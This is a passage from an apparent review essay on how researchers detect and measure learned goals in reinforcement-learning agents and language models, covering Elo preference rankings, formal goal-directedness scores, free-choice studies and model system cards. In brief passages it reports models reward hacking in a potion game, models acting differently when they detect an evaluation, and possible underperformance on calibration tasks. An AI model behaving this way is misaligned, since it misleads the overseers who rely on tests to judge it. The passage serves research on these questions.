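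A set of 276 preferences doesn't have to make sense as a whole. An agent might choose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. To test for coherent preferences, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ and assumed that only the difference in scores matters:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

This is the Elo formula, which chess organisations use to rate players. If A scores 200 points more than B, the agent should choose A about 76% of the time. If B also scores 200 more than C, A is 400 points ahead of C, and the agent should choose A over C about 91% of the time. The first two gaps determine that last figure, so the agent's choices between A and C can prove the model wrong.

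For each agent, the researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes pairs where the agent chose the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart.

The agents may be even more consistent than this figure suggests. In 100 tosses, a fair coin splits 55 to 45 or more unevenly over a third of the time, so some of the pairs counted as clear preferences were probably ties, whose outcomes no ranking could predict.

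However, the ranking also includes objects that agents rarely went for. Brown and Young ranked "reached neither" alongside the objects, which on average scored below it. The ranking is therefore good evidence that agents pursued the objects near the top, but two objects near the bottom may differ only in how often agents happened to reach them.

### How earlier training shapes later choices

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, also the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

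Agents often kept their first-stage preferences after the second stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature had brought it any reward in the second stage.

An old preference could also block a new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the new goal by going to red things, so it had little need to learn about the shape. Similarly, an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone.

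Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It gives every colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. The model simulates training by updating these few values instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. Each stage raises the values of the goal's features until the goal object is valuable enough for the simulated agent to pursue it reliably.

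A simplified example shows why this produces both persistence and blocking. Suppose the system learns the value of every feature equally fast and training stops when the goal object has a value of 2.

| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

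After training on the red diamond, the red cross is already worth 1, so its value has to rise by only 1. Red and cross share that increase equally, so cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

In the full model, agents learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The researchers adjusted 57 numbers, shared by all 298 agents, to match the simulated preferences to the real ones as closely as possible. In the fitted model, cross had a strength of 8.9, red 4.5, diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. This matches how agents followed shape after training on a red cross but colour after training on a red diamond.

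The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% of clear cases, excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training got 72%, so the earlier stage matters. The order of the stages seems to matter less, because a version that ignored it also got about 79%. These percentages come from the data used to fit the models, but the full model's error was barely higher for agents it had not been fitted to.

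This is a promising way to predict an agent's preferences before testing it. But Brown and Young used one kind of network and one seed per agent. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can reverse a preference, the model is probably better at predicting the preferences a kind of training tends to produce than those of a particular agent.

### A goal, or something that catches the eye?

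The consistent choices rule out pure noise, since a randomly wandering agent's choices in some pairs would not predict its choices in others. But they don't show that the agent ranks outcomes by how much it values them. Crosses may produce a stronger response in the network than rings do. Because the strength of a response is a single number, an agent that always went towards the shape with the strongest response would also rank the shapes consistently.

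If an agent trained on red crosses chooses a green cross over a blue ring, it may have the single goal of reaching red crosses and be bad at recognising them. Brown and Young's own model fits this reading well, because training on one object raises the value of other objects according to how similar they are to the first.

The agent may choose its path in at least three ways. It may take each step towards whatever looks strongest, pick a target by its appearance and then find a way there, or weigh how much it values each object against how hard it is to reach. Changes to the maze could distinguish these possibilities.

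| Change to the maze | Steps towards the strongest-looking object | Picks a target by its looks, then navigates | Weighs value against cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a wall in front of the preferred object | Gets stuck at the wall | Goes round | Goes round if the detour is short enough |
| Lengthen the path to it without moving it | Keeps heading straight for it | Takes the longer path | Switches to the other object at some point |
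| Cover it after the agent has seen it | Goes to the object still in view | Probably goes to the object still in view | Goes to the covered object, if it can remember it |

Brown and Young's mazes contained random walls, so their recordings could provide part of the first test. Researchers could pick out the episodes in which the shortest path to the preferred object first leads away from it. If the agents still reach it efficiently, they are doing more than moving towards the strongest visual cue. By the definition used here, that would qualify as a learned goal of reaching objects with a certain appearance, whether or not the agents also weigh the downsides.

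The path-length test would show whether the scores measure how much the agent values each object. Suppose an agent will walk 6 extra steps to get A instead of B, and 4 extra steps to get B instead of C. If it weighs an object's value against the distance to it, it should walk about 10 extra steps to get A instead of C. But an agent that doesn't switch objects when the path gets longer may still have a goal. In training, each step reduced these agents' reward, but only one object at a time gave them any, so they had no reason to learn to compare the distances to two objects.

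Hiding the object is the hardest test to interpret. Brown and Young's agents receive one image at a time and have no memory, so they have no information about an object once it is covered. Even agents with memory might fail because they lack the ability to find it. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* compared two kinds of trained agent with children on tasks with hidden objects. The children did well on all the tasks, while the agents' results were mixed. Researchers would first have to show that an agent can find a hidden object when nothing else is available. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a virtual laboratory that includes tasks of this kind, along with random and hand-coded agents for comparison.

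### Where the object-seeking came from

The agents in Brown and Young's study had not faced these choices between unfamiliar objects before, but every agent had earned reward by going to an object. An agent that crosses a maze to reach a green ring is therefore extending a trained goal to something new. Someone who didn't know this history might think the agent had developed an interest in green rings by itself.

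The same can happen with behaviour that never earned reward directly. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost some when a monster caught it. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and during it they collected shields only about as often as a random agent.

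An agent in Langosco and colleagues' study similarly collected keys it didn't need. It earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained where keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

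Collecting shields and keys would look unrewarded to an observer who saw only the tests, but both objects had helped the agents earn reward in training. To show that a goal can arise without past reward, researchers would need agents that seek out objects that never helped them earn reward at any stage of training.

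## Can goal-directedness be calculated from behaviour alone?

The tests described so far depend on a researcher thinking of the right obstacle or the right pair of objects. Several groups have instead proposed formulas that use an agent's behaviour to calculate how strongly it pursues a goal. All of these formulas face the same difficulty, because any behaviour is the best way of achieving something.

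### The twitching robot

The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. It doesn't seem to have a goal, but we can invent a utility function that it maximises perfectly. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and this one gives 1 to the robot's exact series of twitches and 0 to everything else. A reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, notes that we can do the same for every object in the universe. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that every possible history of behaviour fits some consistent set of preferences.

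The problem remains even if we know what the system would do in every possible situation. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) reports a proof that any deterministic policy, one that involves no chance, is the only optimal policy for some combination of goal and beliefs. For instance, an agent that turns left at every junction is acting optimally if it believes that a single right turn would permanently prevent it from reaching its goal. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an explanation would ever be useful for a real agent, but their framework cannot rank it below a sensible one.

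There are three main ways to exclude invented goals, and researchers often combine them.

- Restrict what the utility function may refer to. If it may mention where the robot ends up but not how the robot moves, it can no longer reward a particular series of twitches. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed if the utility function can refer to the agent's own actions. For this reason, they think it would not be very insightful to score a language model on the text it writes.
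- Penalise complexity. "Reach the lamp" is a short description, while the twitching robot's utility function has to list every twitch. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues, as its title states, that simplicity is not enough when the agent is irrational. An agent that walks past the lamp may not want it, or may want it and have blundered.
- Choose the utility function first and then test it in new situations. A list of yesterday's twitches doesn't predict tomorrow's.

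### Predicting an agent better than chance

MacDermott and colleagues propose maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, with some mistakes, than by assuming that it acts at random.

For a single decision, the noisy pursuit of a goal looks like this:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, u(a,s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, u(a',s)}}.$$

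Here $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the expected utility of that action. The sum is over all available actions $a'$. $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, at large positive values it almost always takes the best action, and at negative values it tends to avoid the goal. Among all policies that do equally well at the goal, this one is the most random, so the prediction requires as few assumptions as possible about the agent beyond its level of success.

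The score of the agent's actual policy $\pi$ for a utility function $U$ is then

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of available actions and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes. The first logarithm measures how well noisy pursuit predicts the agent, and the second how well random choice does. The maximum means that we use whichever $\beta$ predicts best. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If there are several decisions, their terms add up.

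Suppose a maze has a left and a right exit, and before each run a lamp appears behind one of them at random, where the agent can see it. Let the utility be 1 for reaching the lamp and 0 otherwise. For an agent that reaches the lamp 90% of the time, the best $\beta$ is the one that predicts exactly 90%, which is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The score is

$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

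| Agent | Reaches the lamp | Best $\beta$ | Score for "reach the lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the lamp | 100% | unlimited | 0.69 |
| Usually goes to the lamp | 90% | 2.2 | 0.37 |
| Slightly favours the lamp | 60% | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Always turns left | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Usually avoids the lamp | 10% | −2.2 | 0.37 |

The score is an average log-likelihood ratio, so it measures how fast evidence builds up. Ten runs at 0.37 nats each typically favour noisy lamp-seeking over random choice by about 40 to 1. The agent that reaches the lamp 60% of the time would need about 180 runs to provide as much evidence.

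An agent that avoids the lamp scores as highly as one that seeks it, because the lamp's position predicts both agents' choices equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative if the agent does worse than chance.

### What the score owes to the experiment

The agent that always turns left scores 0 only because the lamp moves. If the lamp were always behind the left exit, the same agent would reach it every time and score 0.69, the maximum.

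Changing the candidate goal also changes the result. For the utility "leave by the left exit", the left-turning agent scores 0.69 wherever the lamp is. It may have that goal or only a habit of turning left. To find out, the experimenter would have to start some runs from the opposite side, where reaching the same exit takes a right turn.

MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent has to get from one top corner to the other. The squares between those corners are a cliff, and wind sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they replaced more of a good policy's moves with random ones, the policy's score on the measure fell towards zero.

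They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four, and scored the best policy for each version. The score for reaching the target fell even though every policy was optimal, because success is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for the target when many policies would succeed. But the score stayed high when the researchers used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares described its behaviour better than the goal it had been given.

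Longer tasks allow higher scores. With four possible moves, the maximum is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats per step, or about 28 nats over 20 steps. Comparing two agents' raw scores is therefore misleading unless they faced the same task.

### Agents and devices

Random choice is a weak baseline, since a fixed habit would also outperform it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a more demanding comparison, between describing a system as an agent, by what it is trying to achieve, and as a device, by how it reacts to its inputs. The system is classified by which description is simpler. A falling stone is clearly a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A network that plays Go well is far easier to describe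 by its aim of winning than by its long list of weights.

The method starts by giving each description a probability of one half. After observing some behaviour, it calculates

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}.$$

To test this, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with some proportion of errors. In the device descriptions, a rule determined each move based on the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it.

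| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Made 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The result for random moves shows a weakness of the method. Neither description predicted those moves well, but the method has to divide all the probability between the two, so it assigns a 92% probability to the triangle being a device. The odds only compare the two descriptions, so researchers need a separate check of whether either one predicts the moves well.

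In the lamp example, this method would compare lamp-seeking directly with the habit of turning left, which MEG does not do. While the lamp stayed in the same place, simplicity alone would decide which description the method selected, if it selected either.

Measuring simplicity is a separate problem. One standard approach halves a description's probability for each extra bit of program it needs. But a program for a device can include a general planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. If the method also penalises devices for computing time but does not penalise agents for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising agents more heavily to compensate. This seems reasonable, but the verdict in close cases then depends on how large a penalty the researcher chooses.

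### Comparing an agent with typical reward-seekers

With both methods, someone has to say which goals are possible. The score proposed by Xu and Rivera avoids this by asking whether a policy resembles those that pursue goals in general. Imagine two ways of producing policies. One picks an action at random for each situation. The other invents a random reward function and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score of a policy $\pi_0$ is

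$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random rewards})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random actions})}.$$

In a world with ten situations and four actions in each, there are $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, or about a million. Picking actions at random produces each of them about once in a million tries. If a policy turns up once in 10,000 tries when we start from random rewards, its score is the ratio of the two frequencies, about 100. Xu and Rivera also use a stricter version that compares rewards for only a few situations with rewards spread over all of them, because reaching a rare reward takes more foresight.

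Counting policies is impossible in larger worlds, so a classifier trained on examples of both kinds estimates the score instead. If it gives a policy an 80% probability of having come from random rewards, the score is $0.8/0.2 = 4$.

The test used 10,000 small random worlds. The feature that best identified reward-seeking policies was how rarely they stayed where they were, followed by how many other situations they could reach. This makes sense because most random rewards are somewhere other than the agent's current position. But an agent with an unusual goal could get a low score, since one trying to guard a single square, for example, would look much like one that does nothing.

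Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, scoring either every token of the answer or only one token chosen at random, and trained a classifier to identify from a copy's internal activity which scoring method had been used. The classifier still worked on models fine-tuned with a different set of problems. This shows that the two kinds of training leave recognisable traces, but not that the models scored on a single token pursued goals more than the others did. The classifier also uses the network's internals rather than its behaviour.

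### Scoring language models on goals they are given

A language model that does badly at a task may lack the skill rather than the goal, as may have happened in the larger mazes that Arghal and colleagues used. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of skill. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has for the goal it is given:

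$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated which blocks it would have chosen if it had measured just as carefully during the building task. The score is the real model's improvement over random choice divided by the simulated model's improvement. For example, if two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulated model reaches 17 cm and the real one reaches 16.5 cm, the score is $1.5/2 = 0.75$.

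A study in the spring of 2025 tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without doing so.

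The scores differed from plain performance. GPT-4o was excellent at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but no better than other models when it also had to work out which arrangement to build, so it got a lower score for goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order on a test where a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score measures a fairly general trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

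The correction for skill assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks. If it holds back on those too, the researchers underestimate its abilities and the score comes out too high. Repeated measuring is also not always a sign of persistence, because some weaker models got stuck in a loop and kept producing the same command.

These scores concern only goals stated in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues its assigned goal weakly or also pursues another one. Similarly, an agent that leaves its route to visit a lamp would score lower on the goal of reaching the exit, but we couldn't learn about the lamp from that lower score.

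### Who proposes the goal?

To measure a goal that training produced by accident, researchers first need some idea of what it might be. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this is easier with animals, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations. A language model's drives, if it has any, are much harder to guess. For example, nobody would have listed goblins among ChatGPT's possible goals before users noticed them in its responses.

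Newer methods for inferring goals have the same limitation. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a model to infer an agent's desires, beliefs and destination from its path. The model can only choose them from lists fixed in advance, and the method assumes that the agent takes a nearly shortest route. The researchers could check the answers because they had built the agents and knew their goals.

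MacDermott and colleagues can use a neural network to search a family of utility functions, as they did in CliffWorld. The search may miss the best one, so a low result doesn't rule out a goal. The search also considers only the features of the world that someone chose to record, so if nobody records where the lamp is, it can't find a goal of reaching the lamp.

The search also takes a lot of computation. For each candidate goal, the method has to work out how an agent noisily pursuing it would behave. Recordings of the original agent aren't enough for this, because the method has to try other policies in the same environment. This is easy in a grid of 40 squares, but MacDermott and colleagues say it may be intractable for large systems.

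Objectives are also harder to infer from behaviour when a system can recognise a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual methods for doing so assume that behaviour doesn't depend on who is collecting the data. If a model acts differently when it detects an evaluation, the results of a limited number of tests may fit several objectives equally well.

### A means can score as highly as an end

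Even a high score for a goal the agent does pursue doesn't show whether the agent wants that outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else. Suppose an exit opens only when the agent presses a switch. An agent that cares only about getting out will press the switch in every run, so it will look as determined to press switches as to leave.

MacDermott and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an agent's actions can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the outcome, provided the score allows any utility function over each. The result is useful for detection, because an agent with plans for next week must already show signs of them tomorrow. But it makes the score a poor guide to what an agent would do if circumstances changed. If someone wedged the exit open, an agent that values switches for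 themselves would keep pressing them, while an agent that wants to get out should walk past them.

That test works only if the agent can see that the exit is open and has learned what this means. An agent trained entirely with closed exits might press the switch out of habit.

### Does the goal depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that such scores depend on the observer is broader than the problem of describing a goal precisely. In one of their examples, a mouse next to a black hole falls in whichever way it moves. Random behaviour would look the same as a determined effort to reach the black hole, and they argue that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the observer models the situation. In another, two mice compete for the same cheese and one walks away from it, perhaps because it has a poor sense of smell or because it is trying to mislead its rival.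 The usual formulas assume a single agent, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable when each agent has to anticipate the other.

The people who designed these measures accept much of this. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective. MacDermott and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in crediting something with goals when doing so helps us predict it. They would say that the behaviour of the mouse by the black hole is not evidence for or against its having a goal.

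The observer chooses which goals to consider, but the agent's behaviour determines whether the resulting predictions are correct. Anyone who thinks the left-turning agent wants the lamp will mispredict half its choices once the lamp starts moving. This test seems objective enough for predicting what a system is likely to do next.

The observer's assumptions matter most when there is little behaviour to go on. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. Agent descriptions that allowed a change of goal predicted this path far better than any device description, but those that required a single goal throughout did worse than the device descriptions by a similarly huge margin. Two observers with these different assumptions could have watched the same path and been almost certain of opposite conclusions. They could settle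 the matter by each predicting where the triangle would go next and checking their predictions against its later movement.

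## What do language models choose when given no task, and what will they give up for it?

A goal-directedness score covers only the goals that researchers thought to test. With language models, researchers can partly avoid this problem by assigning no task and observing what the model does. Any subject it keeps returning to may reflect a learned goal, and researchers can then test whether the model still chooses that subject when it has to give something up to do so.

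It is hard to study what language models choose to do without a task because they can't easily do nothing. An animal can sleep, but a model has to produce some text every time the software calls it. Some apparently free activity may just result from this requirement, so the most informative studies give the model a way to stop.

### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its notes from one cycle became its input for the next. The models could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but they couldn't run code.

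The runs fell into three patterns.

- Seven became projects, including all the runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and one of xAI's Grok 4. In one, o3 started with ant colonies, designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave repellent trails, and wrote a program to test it. Since it couldn't run the program, it worked through the code by hand and listed four bugs.
- Four became experiments by the model on itself: two by Claude Sonnet 4 and one each by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Gemini predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, then started by reading its own notes instead.
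- Seven became philosophy about the model's own nature. These were all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1, two of Gemini, and one each of Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.

Szeider concludes that the tendencies are specific to each model and stable across runs. The evidence that models differ is fairly good. If each run's pattern were random, with the frequencies above, there would be only about a 3% chance that three or more of the six models would each show a single pattern in all their runs.

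The evidence that any particular model is stable is much weaker, because a model that starts projects in only 70% of its runs would still have about a one-in-three chance of doing so in all three runs.

The runs may also have been alike because of a low temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At zero, a model always picks the most probable word. Szeider set the temperature between 0 and 0.2. At such settings, three runs from the same prompt can be nearly identical, in which case their agreement adds little evidence beyond a single run.

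This objection doesn't apply equally to every model. Grok 4 ran at temperature zero and still produced all three patterns, so something else must have varied, such as the operator's replies. The setting may also have had no effect on GPT-5, since *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's temperature is always 1. Dozens of runs per model at a normal temperature would settle the question.

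### How much came from the prompt?

The prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that existed in cycles and had memories that persisted between them. A model that then writes about its own continuity is partly following a topic the prompt introduced.

The operator influenced some runs too. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. Gemini then chose emergence as its first subject. In one Opus run, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the model made finitude the theme of its conclusions.

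However, the prompt can't explain why models that all received it behaved so differently. GPT-5 and o3 received the same text about cycles and memories as the other models, but they started building things. The models must have had some tendency of their own, and Szeider considers training on human writing the most plausible source.

The influence of training text is easier to see in a smaller model. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent based on Qwen3-4B invent its own programming tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that check for square numbers. These are standard beginners' exercises, and the researchers note that such tasks are common in training data.

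The agent looked through the files around it only if the prompt encouraged it to explore, and then it often reread the same files repeatedly. It also sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, so it proposed the task again in the next run. Someone who only counted how often the agent returned to a subject could have mistaken this memory fault for interest in the subject.

Researchers could test how much Opus's philosophising depends on the prompt by removing the words about exploration, cycles and memory, and letting the model end the run at any point. If it still chose to philosophise, the prompt would be a poor explanation for that behaviour.

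### "Spiritual bliss"

The best-known pattern of this kind comes from conversations between two copies of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes connecting two copies with prompts such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, they used the word "consciousness" an average of about 96 times per conversation. They then moved on to profuse thanks, poetry, Sanskrit and emojis, and sometimes sent messages containing only blank space. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it emerged without intentional training.

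An attractor is a state that a process tends to fall into from many starting points, which sounds rather like a learned goal. The model reached this state even when it had something else to do. It did so within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, some of which gave it a harmful role.

But two copies of a model could reach bliss from many starting points without either copy aiming for it. They share the same leanings, so if each one answers a warm message with a slightly warmer one, the tone will escalate. If bliss were their goal, and someone interrupted the conversation with a question about train timetables, the copies should answer it and then steer the conversation back.

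Anthropic also ran a version in which the copies could end the conversation at any time. They stopped after about seven turns, typically before anything spiritual happened. This is only moderate evidence against a goal of reaching bliss, because the copies had no memory of earlier conversations and may not have known that continuing could lead to it.

### The pattern disappears

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares several generations of models in the same kind of conversation. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The blissful ending, which Claude Opus 4.1 reached 32% of the time, did not occur from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6 most often ended by exchanging single emojis. Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular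 discussion of why the conversation couldn't end.

Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, especially about whether it had experiences. Anthropic investigated such statements with influence functions, which estimate which training examples most increased the likelihood of a particular output. The examples it identified were often about Claude's character, specifically uncertainty over whether the model is conscious.

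So the model's favourite topic in free conversation was one that Anthropic had trained it on. This is stronger evidence than a general appeal to human writing about AI, because it points to particular training data. Character training could in principle give the model a goal of discussing the topic, but a trained way of talking would explain the conversations just as well. Anthropic calls the model's attraction to the topic excessive.

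The models also rarely pursued anything for long. Some pairs invented a small task, such as writing a sonnet together, but drifted away from it within a few turns. Anthropic observed "a lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective" across models. A model with a strong goal that it could advance by talking should have used the freedom to do so.

Mythos Preview did something that looks like play. When a user repeatedly sent only the word "hi", the model was confused for about seven turns, then began a serial story that could run for 50 to 100 turns. The stories had recurring animal characters and often reached a climax at a round number. They differed between conversations, so the model wasn't following a fixed routine. But it had to answer each "hi", whereas the bumblebees that rolled balls could have walked past them.

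### Choosing between tasks

A more controlled approach is to offer two tasks and ask the model to do whichever it prefers. Researchers can then rank the tasks with Elo scores, as they did with the objects that maze agents chose.

Anthropic included options such as "Do nothing" when it tested Opus 4. The model ranked 87.2% of harmful tasks below these options, but only 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so this result is unsurprising.

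Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 3,600 tasks. Among harmless tasks, it tended to prefer difficult ones, whereas Opus 4 had shown a slight preference for easy ones on a different set. Mythos Preview particularly favored tasks that involved ethical dilemmas, introspection, or inventing worlds and languages.

The researchers then varied the tasks. Mythos Preview liked inventing new kinds of music, mathematics or ecological systems as much as inventing languages. It liked the language task much less when the task was reduced to a simple vocabulary list. The model therefore seems to favour complexity and novelty over languages as such.

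Rewording the question usually made little difference to the rankings, which correlated at 0.73 to 0.89. But when the researchers asked which task was most helpful, the ranking correlated only 0.48 with the original. In one case, Mythos Preview chose designing an art installation about how an animal senses the world over designing a cheap water filter, though it acknowledged that the filter would be more useful.

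This is evidence that the model doesn't simply pick whatever it judges most helpful. Training could still have produced the preference another way, for example if graders gave high scores to rich answers to demanding questions.

A model's reported preferences can also differ from its choices. Eleos AI Research, which assessed Mythos Preview for Anthropic, found that the model was largely consistent in reporting which tasks it preferred. Among harmless tasks, though, these reports only weakly predicted its choices.

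Hypothetical trade-offs have a similar weakness. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose between better treatment for itself, such as having a say in its training, and saving a user several hours of work. It chose its own treatment 59% of the time under neutral wording, and more than 80% of the time when the question came from the company's "model welfare team". Even then, it chose its own treatment only 12% of the time when the alternative was preventing a minor harm, such as an insulting message. The model gave up nothing by answering, and the large effect of who was asking suggests that it was partly giving the answer that seemed to be expected.

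### Choosing goals in a potion game

Molinaro and colleagues compared models with people in a game where players set their own goals. In each round, a player picks one of six potions, then tries to guess which ingredients go into it and in what order. Some potions need two ingredients and others four, and the player learns only whether the attempt worked.

After some practice, players had 144 rounds in which they could choose any of six potions, then took a surprise test on all six. The 175 human participants received no extra payment for learning recipes. Each of five models played a text version 50 times. One of them, Centaur, is a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour.

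| Player | Chose the same potion as in the round before | Successful attempts in free rounds | Correct in surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept making it. A player who knows one of the six recipes and gets the rest wrong scores about 17% on the surprise test, which is close to GPT-5's result. Asking it to reason step by step didn't make it explore more. Its success rate in the free rounds rose to 99%, and it repeated its previous choice 98% of the time.

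In all 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most often chose whichever potion came first in the list, and it kept trying to brew that potion despite failing 93% of the time. The researchers had varied the order of the list, so the model was favouring the first position rather than a particular potion. Its failure rate also depended on the wording of the task. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, its success rate rose from 7% to 45%.

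Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition of a known recipe as reward hacking, or exploiting an easy way to get positive feedback. It may be simpler to say that these models treated "correct" as the point of the game, as it was in much of their training. People played to learn, often testing ingredients in a systematic order, and after learning several recipes they tended to rehearse them in cycles.

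Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It passed up easy successes with recipes it knew in order to learn others, although learning them earned nothing. Role-playing a keen apprentice alchemist probably doesn't explain this, because the model still scored 98% on the surprise test when invented words replaced the potions and ingredients. It may have learned a general goal of finding out how things work, or it may have read a list of six possible goals as a request to master all six. Penalizing it for each new recipe would help to distinguish these explanations.

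### Four rooms of letters

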